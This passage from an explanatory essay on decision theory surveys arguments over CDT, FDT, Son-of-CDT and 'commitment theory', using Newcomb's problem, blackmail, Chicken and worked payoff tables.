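- without the pill: a trillionth of $1,000,000

The pill is worth taking unless she values her life at more than about a million trillion dollars. People run greater risks for much less whenever they drive to a shop, so taking it seems rational. Suppose she takes it, the predictor makes its one mistake in a trillion, and she is looking at a bomb. She will die horribly if she opens the box, but she could leave it alone and go home to her family. Garfinkel found opening the box deeply irrational. He saw nothing odd about having taken the pill, because he thought it could be rational to commit to acting irrationally later.

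The principle of No Self-Effacement rules out this combination. Later in the exchange, Garfinkel formulated it as the claim that if committing to a procedure is rational, so is everything the procedure then makes the agent do. This claim conflicts with Don't Make Things Worse in a risk-free version of Newcomb's problem, where the boxes are transparent and a perfect predictor will examine the agent on Tuesday.

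1. On Monday, she is certain to get $1,000,000 if she commits herself to one-boxing and certain to get $1,000 if she does not. By Don't Make Things Worse, it is not rational to refuse to commit. If anything is rational for her on Monday, it is committing.
2. By No Self-Effacement, it is then rational for her to leave the $1,000 behind on Wednesday.
3. On Wednesday, she can see the million, and leaving the $1,000 will definitely make her $1,000 poorer. By Don't Make Things Worse, leaving it is not rational.

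Anyone who keeps both "No Self-Effacement" and "Don't Make Things Worse" has to say that nothing the agent could do on Monday is rational. Garfinkel gave up "No Self-Effacement". Bensinger found "Don't Make Things Worse" plausible at first glance, but pointed out that a general policy of following it makes things worse.

Bensinger also quoted Demski, who compared someone facing the bomb to a gambler who loses a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one in her favour and then complains that it was a bad bet. In comments on MacAskill's essay, Demski added that a decision problem should specify how agents come to face it, and that the fair test is how well they do across everything that might have happened on the way. This explains why FDT gives the advice it does, but the person facing the bomb can still avoid it, unlike the gambler, who has no choice left to make.

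Another participant thought the conflict needed explaining. Opening the box makes things worse from the woman's present point of view but better from her earlier one. According to UDT, this is because she used to care about two possibilities, one where the box holds a million and one where it holds a bomb, and stopped caring about the first when she saw the bomb. On this account, learning what was in the box affected her much as a change of desires would. The participant admitted that people do change in this way, that it is unclear whether they should, and that this makes UDT less compelling.

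Someone else questioned how much the principle supports R_CDT. They argued that it sounds just as plausible that a *rational person* would never make a decision that definitely makes things worse. R_CDT conflicts with that version, since it requires people to become agents who will make such decisions. If the intuition is too vague to favour one wording, it does not fully support R_CDT. Garfinkel replied that his intuition was about acts, and that he felt very little resistance to committing to a policy that would sometimes make things worse.

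### Whether Son-of-CDT earns less

Bensinger thought he could do without No Self-Effacement. A believer in R_CDT who can choose her own procedure will choose Son-of-CDT, which he called the worst of both worlds. Son-of-CDT leaves $1,000 behind whenever the predictor examined it after the switch, so it violates even Don't Make Things Worse. It also earns less than FDT because it loses to anyone who has an old copy of the agent's program.

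Garfinkel also thought that Son-of-CDT was an ugly procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a vote that costs each of ten people $1,000 to attend and pays each of them $1,000,000 if all ten attend. FDT agents who know that they reason alike will go. In Bensinger's similar example, a woman who switched to Son-of-CDT at 20 will cooperate with a group of friends because of a summer they spent together after the switch, but not because of their shared childhood. Garfinkel doubted that she would take either into account, since altering only herself would not get the others to vote. Under the rule that Soares and Fallenstein derived, the summer matters only if her new way of choosing helped to shape theirs. Garfinkel did not think that the ugliness of a procedure was evidence against the standard that recommends it.

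On the first charge, he replied that Don't Make Things Worse is about which acts are rational. Both that principle and R_CDT imply that Son-of-CDT acts irrationally when it leaves the money. To conclude from this that R_CDT is false, Bensinger would again need the premise that a procedure worth committing to never produces irrational acts. That premise is inconsistent with Don't Make Things Worse, so he could not use both.

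The charge that Son-of-CDT gets less utility relies on neither principle, but it does depend on how one counts utility. Garfinkel defined Son-of-CDT as whichever procedure would *cause* the largest increase in expected utility if the agent adopted it, so by that measure no procedure the agent could adopt does better. FDT may do better if one also counts what the agent's choice of procedure indicates about predictions already made. A believer in R_CDT sees no reason to count that evidence, and an argument that starts by counting it assumes that R_CDT is false.

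Bensinger answered that one should compare the utility that agents actually get on average, because each theory has its own definition of expected utility. Garfinkel found this puzzling, because some people accept terrible gambles and win, and nobody thinks this makes them rational. Averaging over enough agents would remove the effect of luck, but one would still have to decide which agents to include and what to hold fixed.

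### Looking for a neutral count

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, makes the most careful attempt to say how to make such a comparison. He thinks researchers should test decision theories as pharmacists test drugs, by varying one thing and observing the effect on another, though they can do this with thought experiments. In Newcomb's problem, they could vary the act while holding the contents of the closed box fixed, and the people assigned to two-box would always end up $1,000 richer than those assigned to one-box. They could instead assign people a theory before the predictor examines them, and those given a theory that recommends one-boxing would usually get the million. On this account, one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about what the experiment should vary, and both could accept a causal definition of expected utility.

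In a fair trial, the agents must have accurate beliefs and unlimited time to calculate, and the rewards must depend on what an agent does or would do, not on which theory she holds. Defenders of FDT use a similar condition on rewards as their test of fairness. In the smoking lesion problem, neither a person's act nor her theory affects the lesion, so both kinds of trial favour smoking.

The last condition is hard to apply. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone who keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The FDT agent is always punished, while followers of CDT and EDT may escape. The punishment depends only on what people do, yet the arrangement plainly discriminates against FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares do not know how to exclude such cases in general.

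Greene prefers to vary theories. He finds it odd that being rational could hold an agent back once a trial has removed all differences in belief, ability and luck. This idea is attractive but close to the one in dispute. Schwarz thinks that rationality can hold people back, and he would not expect a trial of theories to show which acts are rational.

People who agree to vary theories still have to decide when the trial begins. Greene starts it when the agent can adopt a theory, and holds fixed everything her adopting it could not affect. If the predictor acted before she was born, he thinks the experiment tests whatever produced her rather than her rationality. He found a related difficulty in the causal version of Meacham's cohesive decision theory. The theory requires an agent to choose a strategy as if she had no evidence, so she cannot tell whether the prediction is still to come, and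 it is unclear what probability she should give to this.

The starting point decides whether Son-of-CDT earns less than FDT. Recall the agent that can rewrite itself on Monday and then meets two infallible predictors, one with a copy of its program from Sunday and the other with a copy from Tuesday. An experimenter could compare the two procedures in at least three ways:

| Comparison | Son-of-CDT | FDT |
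|---|---|---|
| Agents that ran CDT until Monday, against agents that always ran FDT | $1,001,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Agents that ran CDT until Monday, when the experimenter installs one procedure or the other | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Agents that choose a procedure for themselves on Monday, while the experimenter only watches | $1,001,000 | $2,000,000 |

When the experimenter installs the procedure, the first predictor still expects the agent to become Son-of-CDT and leaves the closed box empty, so the agent with FDT gives up $1,000 and gets nothing. The predictor is infallible about agents that nobody interferes with, but it did not foresee the experimenter. When the experimenter only watches, any agent that adopts FDT on Monday was already programmed on Sunday to do so, and the predictor has filled the box.

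Bensinger's claim that Son-of-CDT earns less is true if we compare lifelong followers, or if the experimenter only watches. Garfinkel's reply is true if the experimenter installs the procedure. Greene's causal method requires this last comparison if Monday is the agent's first chance to adopt a theory. All three comparisons use actual dollars, and no agent is punished for its theory in any of them. Choosing between them requires deciding whether to hold Sunday's prediction fixed, which CDT and FDT disagree about.

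The participant who had questioned the wording of Don't Make Things Worse suggested that there may be no single correct standard. Kenneth Arrow proved that no system for combining voters' rankings can have every desirable property, and standards of rationality might be similar. Garfinkel thought it quite possible that no standard is correct. But he argued that when people discover that two of their expectations of something are incompatible, it can be more natural to give up one of them than to conclude that the thing does not exist.

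## Whether committing to a theory's choices is the same as holding the theory, 2023 to 2026

Garfinkel and Bensinger agreed on much about which dispositions benefit an agent, but disagreed about which acts are rational. Schmied (2026), in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, suggested that people who share Garfinkel's view of rationality can keep it and still act as FDT recommends, by making one very general commitment and accepting that it will sometimes lead them to act irrationally.

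### The great commitment

Elias Schmied's first example is a blackmailer who threatens to publish something embarrassing about a woman unless she pays him $100. Like the earlier blackmailers, he threatens only people he expects to pay, so everyone agrees that she should bind herself to refuse if she can do it before he makes his prediction. Since many situations are like this, Schmied proposes that she commit now to always doing whatever it would have been good to precommit to. He calls this the great commitment, thinks it is good by definition, and says that anyone who has made it has become an FDT agent "for all intents and purposes".

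An agent can commit to a theory's choices without changing her beliefs about rationality. In Schmied's version of Parfit's desert story, the rescued traveller stands at a cash machine, thinks that paying is obviously irrational, and pays because he cannot imagine doing anything else. Schmied uses "decision theory" for the study of which choices are rational, and "commitment theory" for the study of how people should force their future selves to be irrational. He also rewrites the Bomb case so that a woman who takes the safe box must spend a few hours cleaning instead of losing $100. She wants the safe box, but works out that her earlier self would have accepted a tiny risk of burning to avoid the cleaning. Out of loyalty to that self, she takes the box with the bomb.

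Schmied thinks people can make such commitments, since someone who resolves at night to get up early often does. Several readers doubted that they would keep their resolve when faced with a bomb. One reader would give up a few hundred dollars because an earlier self would have wanted it, but would not burn to death, and accepted having to clean up after the safe box as a consequence. A good predictor would know about this limit, so the commitment would not help in cases beyond it.

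Another reader worried about locking in a bad commitment. Schmied answered that the commitment's exact content can be investigated later, and that anyone who finds it requires something crazy can decide that she never meant that. This makes the commitment safer but weaker, because someone being blackmailed has a strong motive to decide that she never meant to include this particular blackmailer, and he may foresee that she will.

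Schmied also argues that MacAskill's proposal, which judges characters and rules by their causal effects, does not go far enough. In one version of the case known as counterfactual mugging, a predictor asks a woman for $100 after a bet settled by a distant digit of π instead of a coin toss. She hears about the bet only after learning that the digit went against her. If she then asks whether it would be useful to be someone who pays, the answer is no, because the digit could never have been different. The great commitment tells her to ask what she would have committed to before she knew the digit, so she pays.

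Schmied recommends commitment theory as something both sides could accept first, though it is not his own view. He thinks supporters of FDT are closer to the truth, and the essay's series, *Decision theory and metaphysics*, goes on to defend the metaphysics he thinks they need.

### Committing late

Whether the great commitment is good by definition depends on the date used to judge what was good to commit to. Suppose the woman makes it on Monday, and on Wednesday she meets Newcomb's problem with a predictor that acted on Sunday. If she committed herself to whatever it was good to commit to on Monday, by CDT's standard, she must take both boxes. If she committed herself to whatever it would have been good to commit to before the predictor acted, she must leave the $1,000. A causal decision theorist can agree that the first commitment is good by definition, but she has no reason to make the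 second. In the comments on Schmied's essay, Yudkowsky objected that a CDT agent who makes a grand commitment turns into Son-of-CDT, which is not FDT and loses to agents that committed themselves earlier.

Schmied replied that this hardly matters for people, because nobody has predicted their uncommitted selves closely enough. A predictor would have to distinguish someone who was going to make the great commitment from someone who was going to adopt FDT, and the two are very similar.

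A rough calculation shows how fine the distinction would have to be. Suppose Sunday's predictor is more likely, by an amount δ, to fill the closed box for a woman who will adopt FDT on Monday than for one who will make the causal commitment. If the first woman one-boxes and the second two-boxes, the first earns more on average by

$$\delta \times \$1{,}000{,}000 - \$1{,}000$$

This is positive if δ is above 0.1%. If the closed box could hold only $10,000, δ would have to be above 10%. When δ is below the threshold, FDT itself recommends taking both boxes, so committing late costs her nothing.

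Schmied therefore seems right about most of ordinary life. An old friend's opinion of the woman probably does not depend on which of two obscure views she will come to hold, and friends seldom offer each other stakes of a thousand to one. But he extends the claim to almost all agents in the universe, and the claim is much less secure for artificial ones. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, point out that other agents can copy or inspect an AI system's code, while people rarely meet exact copies of themselves. Someone with an old copy of the system could run it and see which commitment it goes on to make. Then δ could be close to 1, and retro-blackmail becomes possible.

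One reader pointed out that what the woman commits to also depends on her starting theory. EDT might lead her to cooperate with distant civilizations that reason as she does, but CDT would not.

### Choosing a rule and ignoring what one sees

MacDermott and colleagues separate the part of FDT that a commitment can supply from the part that it cannot. They draw Newcomb's problem as a causal graph of the agent's decision *D*, the prediction *P* and the resulting utility *U*. They then give each variable a "mechanism", which determines how it responds to its causes, and call the result a mechanised causal graph. The mechanism of the decision, *D̃*, is the agent's decision rule, which specifies what she would do after each thing she might observe. The rule influences her decision, and also the prediction, because the predictor responds to the rule.

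If *Obs* stands for what the agent has observed, the three theories calculate the value of her options as follows:

$$\text{EDT:}\quad E[U \mid D = d,\ Obs = obs]$$

$$\text{CDT:}\quad E[U \mid do(D = d),\ Obs = obs]$$

$$\text{FDT:}\quad E[U \mid do(\tilde{D} = \tilde{d})]$$

The "do" marks a variable that someone sets from outside, cutting it off from its usual causes. Setting the decision this way leaves the prediction unchanged, while setting the rule changes both the decision and the prediction.

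The FDT agent chooses a rule instead of a decision, and she also stops conditioning on what she has observed. MacDermott and colleagues show that acting as one would have precommitted to act requires both changes. Suppose the boxes are transparent and the agent sees the million. If she compares rules but still takes into account what she sees, the box is full under every rule, and the rule of taking both boxes looks better by $1,000. Once she ignores what she sees, her rule makes a difference to whether the box is full. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the rule "take one box if it is full, and otherwise take the $1,000" is worth

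0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

MacDermott and colleagues add that an agent who never had the chance to bind herself can still get this by acting as she would have wanted to be bound. This is close to Schmied's great commitment. But their graph doesn't show when she adopted the rule, and it assumes that the predictor responded to the rule she uses when she chooses. If the predictor examined her on Sunday and she adopted a new rule on Monday, CDT would not allow an arrow from the new rule to the prediction.

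FDT also relies on an unusual idea of causation, on which changing an agent's rule changes her twin's too. This matters in a Prisoner's Dilemma between two programs with the same source code. In the table, "updateless" means that the agent chooses a rule and ignores her observations:

| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Prisoner's Dilemma with a twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
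| CDT | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

A causal decision theorist who makes the great commitment will behave, at best, like a follower of updateless CDT, and she will still defect against a twin who already exists. Schmied accepts that people also need the right account of what depends on their decisions, but he treats this as a separate question and thinks the commitment works well with EDT. His statement that she has become an FDT agent is therefore true only if she already had the right account or never meets anyone like her twin.

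FDT's idea of causation is hard to test. One can learn the effects of an act by assigning acts at random to people like oneself, as long as the predictor cannot foresee the assignment. But MacDermott and colleagues say that nobody knows, even in principle, how to find out by experiment what would happen if a piece of code produced a different rule everywhere. They think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since it needs only ordinary statistics and the two disagree mainly about cases, such as the smoking lesion, that philosophers suspect are badly defined.

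### What decision theory is about

The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog thinks this difficulty is fatal to FDT. According to *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), the predictor in Newcomb's problem probably uses only a rough model of the agent. FDT then depends on what a merely similar algorithm would have done if the agent's own had given a different answer, and the blogger sees no fact that could settle this. One reader proposed that two systems run the same algorithm if knowing one's output helps in working out the other's. This test handles two calculators that differ only in how they write minus signs. But ordinary evidence about another person's choice also helps in working it out, and FDT is supposed to ignore correlations that are only evidence.

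The blogger also objects that supporters of FDT have changed the subject. The blogger grants that people who never pay blackmailers are better off, but holds that a decision theory should identify which decision is rational when someone has to make it. Which dispositions are useful and how to program an AI system are, for the blogger, interesting but separate questions. In one of the essay's examples, everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep, and a predictor wakes only the people it expects to cut off a leg, for no benefit, thirty years later. According to FDT, those who wake up should cut off the leg when the time comes. The blogger finds this absurd because by then they are certain to be awake.

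*Dissolving confusion around functional decision theory*, a post on LessWrong, defends the opposite view, that decision theory is about which source code an agent should run, not which choice it should make. A sympathetic reviewer observed that functional decision theory is supposed to apply to people too, and people do not control their source code.

One reader of the blogger's essay called it an attempt to win by definition. Another pointed out that people often compare the theories unfairly. They allow a follower of CDT to "decide to follow FDT", which would bind her to act differently later, but assume that she has no other way of binding herself. If she can bind herself by adopting FDT, it is hard to see why she could not make a narrower commitment and keep CDT. A third reader, who preferred EDT to CDT and FDT, thought it wishful thinking to expect the true theory of rationality to be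 consistent over time.

In the comments on Schmied's essay, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran proposed that CDT is right about which act is rational and FDT is right about which decision algorithm is rational. In his view, people assume that the rational algorithm will output the rational act, and Newcomb's problem shows that it does not. He compares the disagreement to the one between utilitarians who judge single acts and those who judge rules.

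Yudkowsky rejected the settlement. An FDT agent treats her algorithm as fixed and asks which output it should have, rather than imagining replacing it with another, so FDT is a theory about the decision she is making now. Schmied also disagreed with Easwaran, because supporters of FDT claim that the act itself is correct. Wei Dai, who devised UDT, had a related complaint about commitment theory. He did not want to concede that people should force themselves to be irrational when no one had ruled out a better account of rationality, on which they should always do what is rational. Schmied suggested that rationality might have two sides, one for decisions and the other for commitments.

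The woman who has just received a blackmailer's demand can only pay or refuse, however people divide up the word "rational". If Easwaran is right, paying is the rational act and refusing is what the rational algorithm would output. She still has to decide whether to follow the algorithm, and that is a choice between acts. On the blogger's view she should pay if she can, while on Yudkowsky's she should refuse and there is no separate question about the act.

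### When the agent thinks of something new

An agent that commits to doing whatever it would have been good to commit to also has to deal with possibilities it had never considered. Macé, Clifton and Kollin studied this problem in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) because they feared that advanced AI systems would rush into commitments. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws her steering wheel out of the window first will win, provided the other driver sees it. Agents in this position have a motive to commit before they have thought of everything that matters.

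In their example, Alice plays Chicken against a driver who predicts her policy perfectly and moves first. A normal opponent swerves if he predicts that she will drive straight on whatever he does. A crazy opponent never swerves. Alice's payoffs are:

| Alice's policy | Normal opponent | Crazy opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Always drive on | 0 | −10 |
| Swerve if the opponent drives on | −1 | −1 |

If *c* is the probability that her opponent is crazy, always driving on is worth −10*c* and the other policy is worth −1. She should always drive on if *c* is below one tenth.

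Now suppose that Alice has never thought of crazy opponents. She commits to always driving on, and expects her opponent to swerve. He keeps coming, and it occurs to her that he might be crazy. Macé and colleagues call her closed-minded if she sticks to her plan and crashes. If she is open-minded, she asks what probability she *should* have given to crazy opponents at the start, had she thought of them, and follows the policy that would then have looked best. If that probability is a half, always driving on was worth −5, so she swerves.

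She still does not treat her opponent's behaviour as evidence. If she decides that she should have given crazy opponents a probability of 5%, always driving on was worth −0.5, which is better than −1. She therefore drives on, although by now her opponent is almost certainly crazy. Being open-minded lets her revise her policy to account for possibilities she had failed to imagine, but she does not revise it because she was unlucky in the opponent she met.

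It also gives other people a way to manipulate her. If a normal opponent knows that she will swerve once she thinks of crazy drivers, he can keep driving to make her think of them. Macé and colleagues show that no rule can always both choose the policy that looks best from the corrected starting point and avoid this kind of exploitation. They would rather accept some exploitation. Schmied doubts that the proposal works, but regards it as the kind of research commitment theory needs.

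An open-minded agent may also want to stop being open-minded. Macé and colleagues give three possible reasons: the procedure may take too much computation, the agent may fear acquiring beliefs or preferences that it now rejects, or others may respond better to a fixed policy, perhaps because they find it easier to simulate. The CDT agent rewrote itself before Newcomb's problem for the last of these reasons.

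### Three ways of refusing a blackmailer

Schwarz describes how binding oneself to a plan can turn into adopting a new decision theory. Someone who has bound herself carries out her plan blindly. If she instead chooses each act deliberately, because agents who do well are disposed to choose it, she is following a non-standard decision theory such as FDT. Three women who all refuse to pay the same blackmailer illustrate the difference.

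The blackmailer wants $100 from each of them. Publishing what he knows would cost each of them $5,000. He examines them on Tuesday and is wrong about one person in a thousand.

- **Anna** accepts CDT. On Monday she signed a contract under which she forfeits $20,000 if she ever gives money to a blackmailer.
- **Bea** also accepts CDT. On Monday she changed her desires, as MacIntosh recommends, and she now minds giving money to a blackmailer as much as losing $8,000.
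- **Clara** wants what she always wanted, but the arguments for FDT have persuaded her.

By a rare mistake, the blackmailer sends all three his demand on Wednesday. Each woman's costs from then on, measured by her present desires, are:

| | Cost of refusing | Cost of paying |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | $5,000 | $20,100 |
| Bea | $5,000 | $8,100 |
| Clara | $5,000 | $100 |

All three refuse to pay. Refusing is the cheaper option for Anna and Bea. It is the more expensive option for Clara, but she refuses because refusers lose $5 on average (a thousandth of $5,000), while payers lose about $100.

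Suppose that on Wednesday a lawyer offers to cancel Anna's contract for a fee. She could then pay the blackmailer and save $4,900, so she will pay the lawyer anything up to that amount. On Monday evening, before the blackmailer had examined her, she would have refused the offer because the contract was still protecting her. The contract no longer protects her if the blackmailer knows on Tuesday that the lawyer will be available.

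Someone offers Bea a pill that will restore her old desires. She knows she would then pay the blackmailer, which by her present desires is $3,100 worse than refusing, so she would take the pill only if someone gave her more than $3,100. Clara has no contract to cancel and no old desires to restore, and FDT recommends against switching to CDT for an afternoon in order to pay.

The women also differ if the prediction came before the commitment. Suppose the blackmailer examined them on Sunday, well enough to foresee everything they would do on Monday, and Anna and Bea know he is the only blackmailer they will ever meet. Under CDT, Anna should not sign the contract and Bea should keep her old desires, since neither change can now affect the prediction. They will pay on Wednesday, as he foresaw. If they expect other blackmailers later, they should commit but make an exception for this one. A contract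 without the exception would cost Anna $5,000. MacIntosh's nuclear leader made a similar exception for attackers she could never have deterred.

Clara refuses to pay, even if she first read about FDT on Monday. If the blackmailer could tell on Sunday that she would accept it, he almost certainly left her alone. If his prediction would have been the same whatever she concluded, FDT allows her to pay.

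The last difference appears in cases nobody foresaw. Suppose a blackmailer demands a favour instead of money, and doing it would be as bad for each woman as losing $100. Anna's contract covers only money, so she does the favour, and a blackmailer who has read the contract will know to ask for one. Bea does the favour too if she came to dislike handing over money, but she refuses if she came to dislike giving in to threats. Clara refuses for the same reason as before.

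Next, a machine sends the original demand to everyone, without predicting anything. Anna and Bea refuse and lose $5,000 each, although their refusal could not have deterred it. Clara pays the $100 if she can tell that the demand came from a machine. If she cannot tell, and had never thought of such machines, she is in Alice's position. An open-minded Clara asks what probability she should have given, at the start, to facing such a machine instead of a blackmailer who predicts. She refuses only if that probability is below about 2%, because above that the risk of losing $5,000 outweighs the $100.

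If a hypnotist offers to dissolve a woman's commitment on Wednesday, and the commitment is Schmied's great commitment, she thinks, like Anna, that accepting would be rational. But the commitment also covers such offers, because it would have been good to precommit to refusing them, so if it holds she declines, like Clara. In an unforeseen case she has no contract to read, so she has to work out what it would have been good to commit to, which requires a view about what depends on her choice. If that view is causal, she will pay the blackmailer who examined her on Sunday.

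One reader of the June essay suspected that some supporters of FDT neither believe the theory nor are committed to its choices. The reader suggested that the best strategy is to recommend one-boxing all one's life, one-box whenever the stakes are low, and take both boxes the first time it really matters. That would work against a predictor that goes by reputation, but one that can read the person's actual reasoning would leave the closed box empty.
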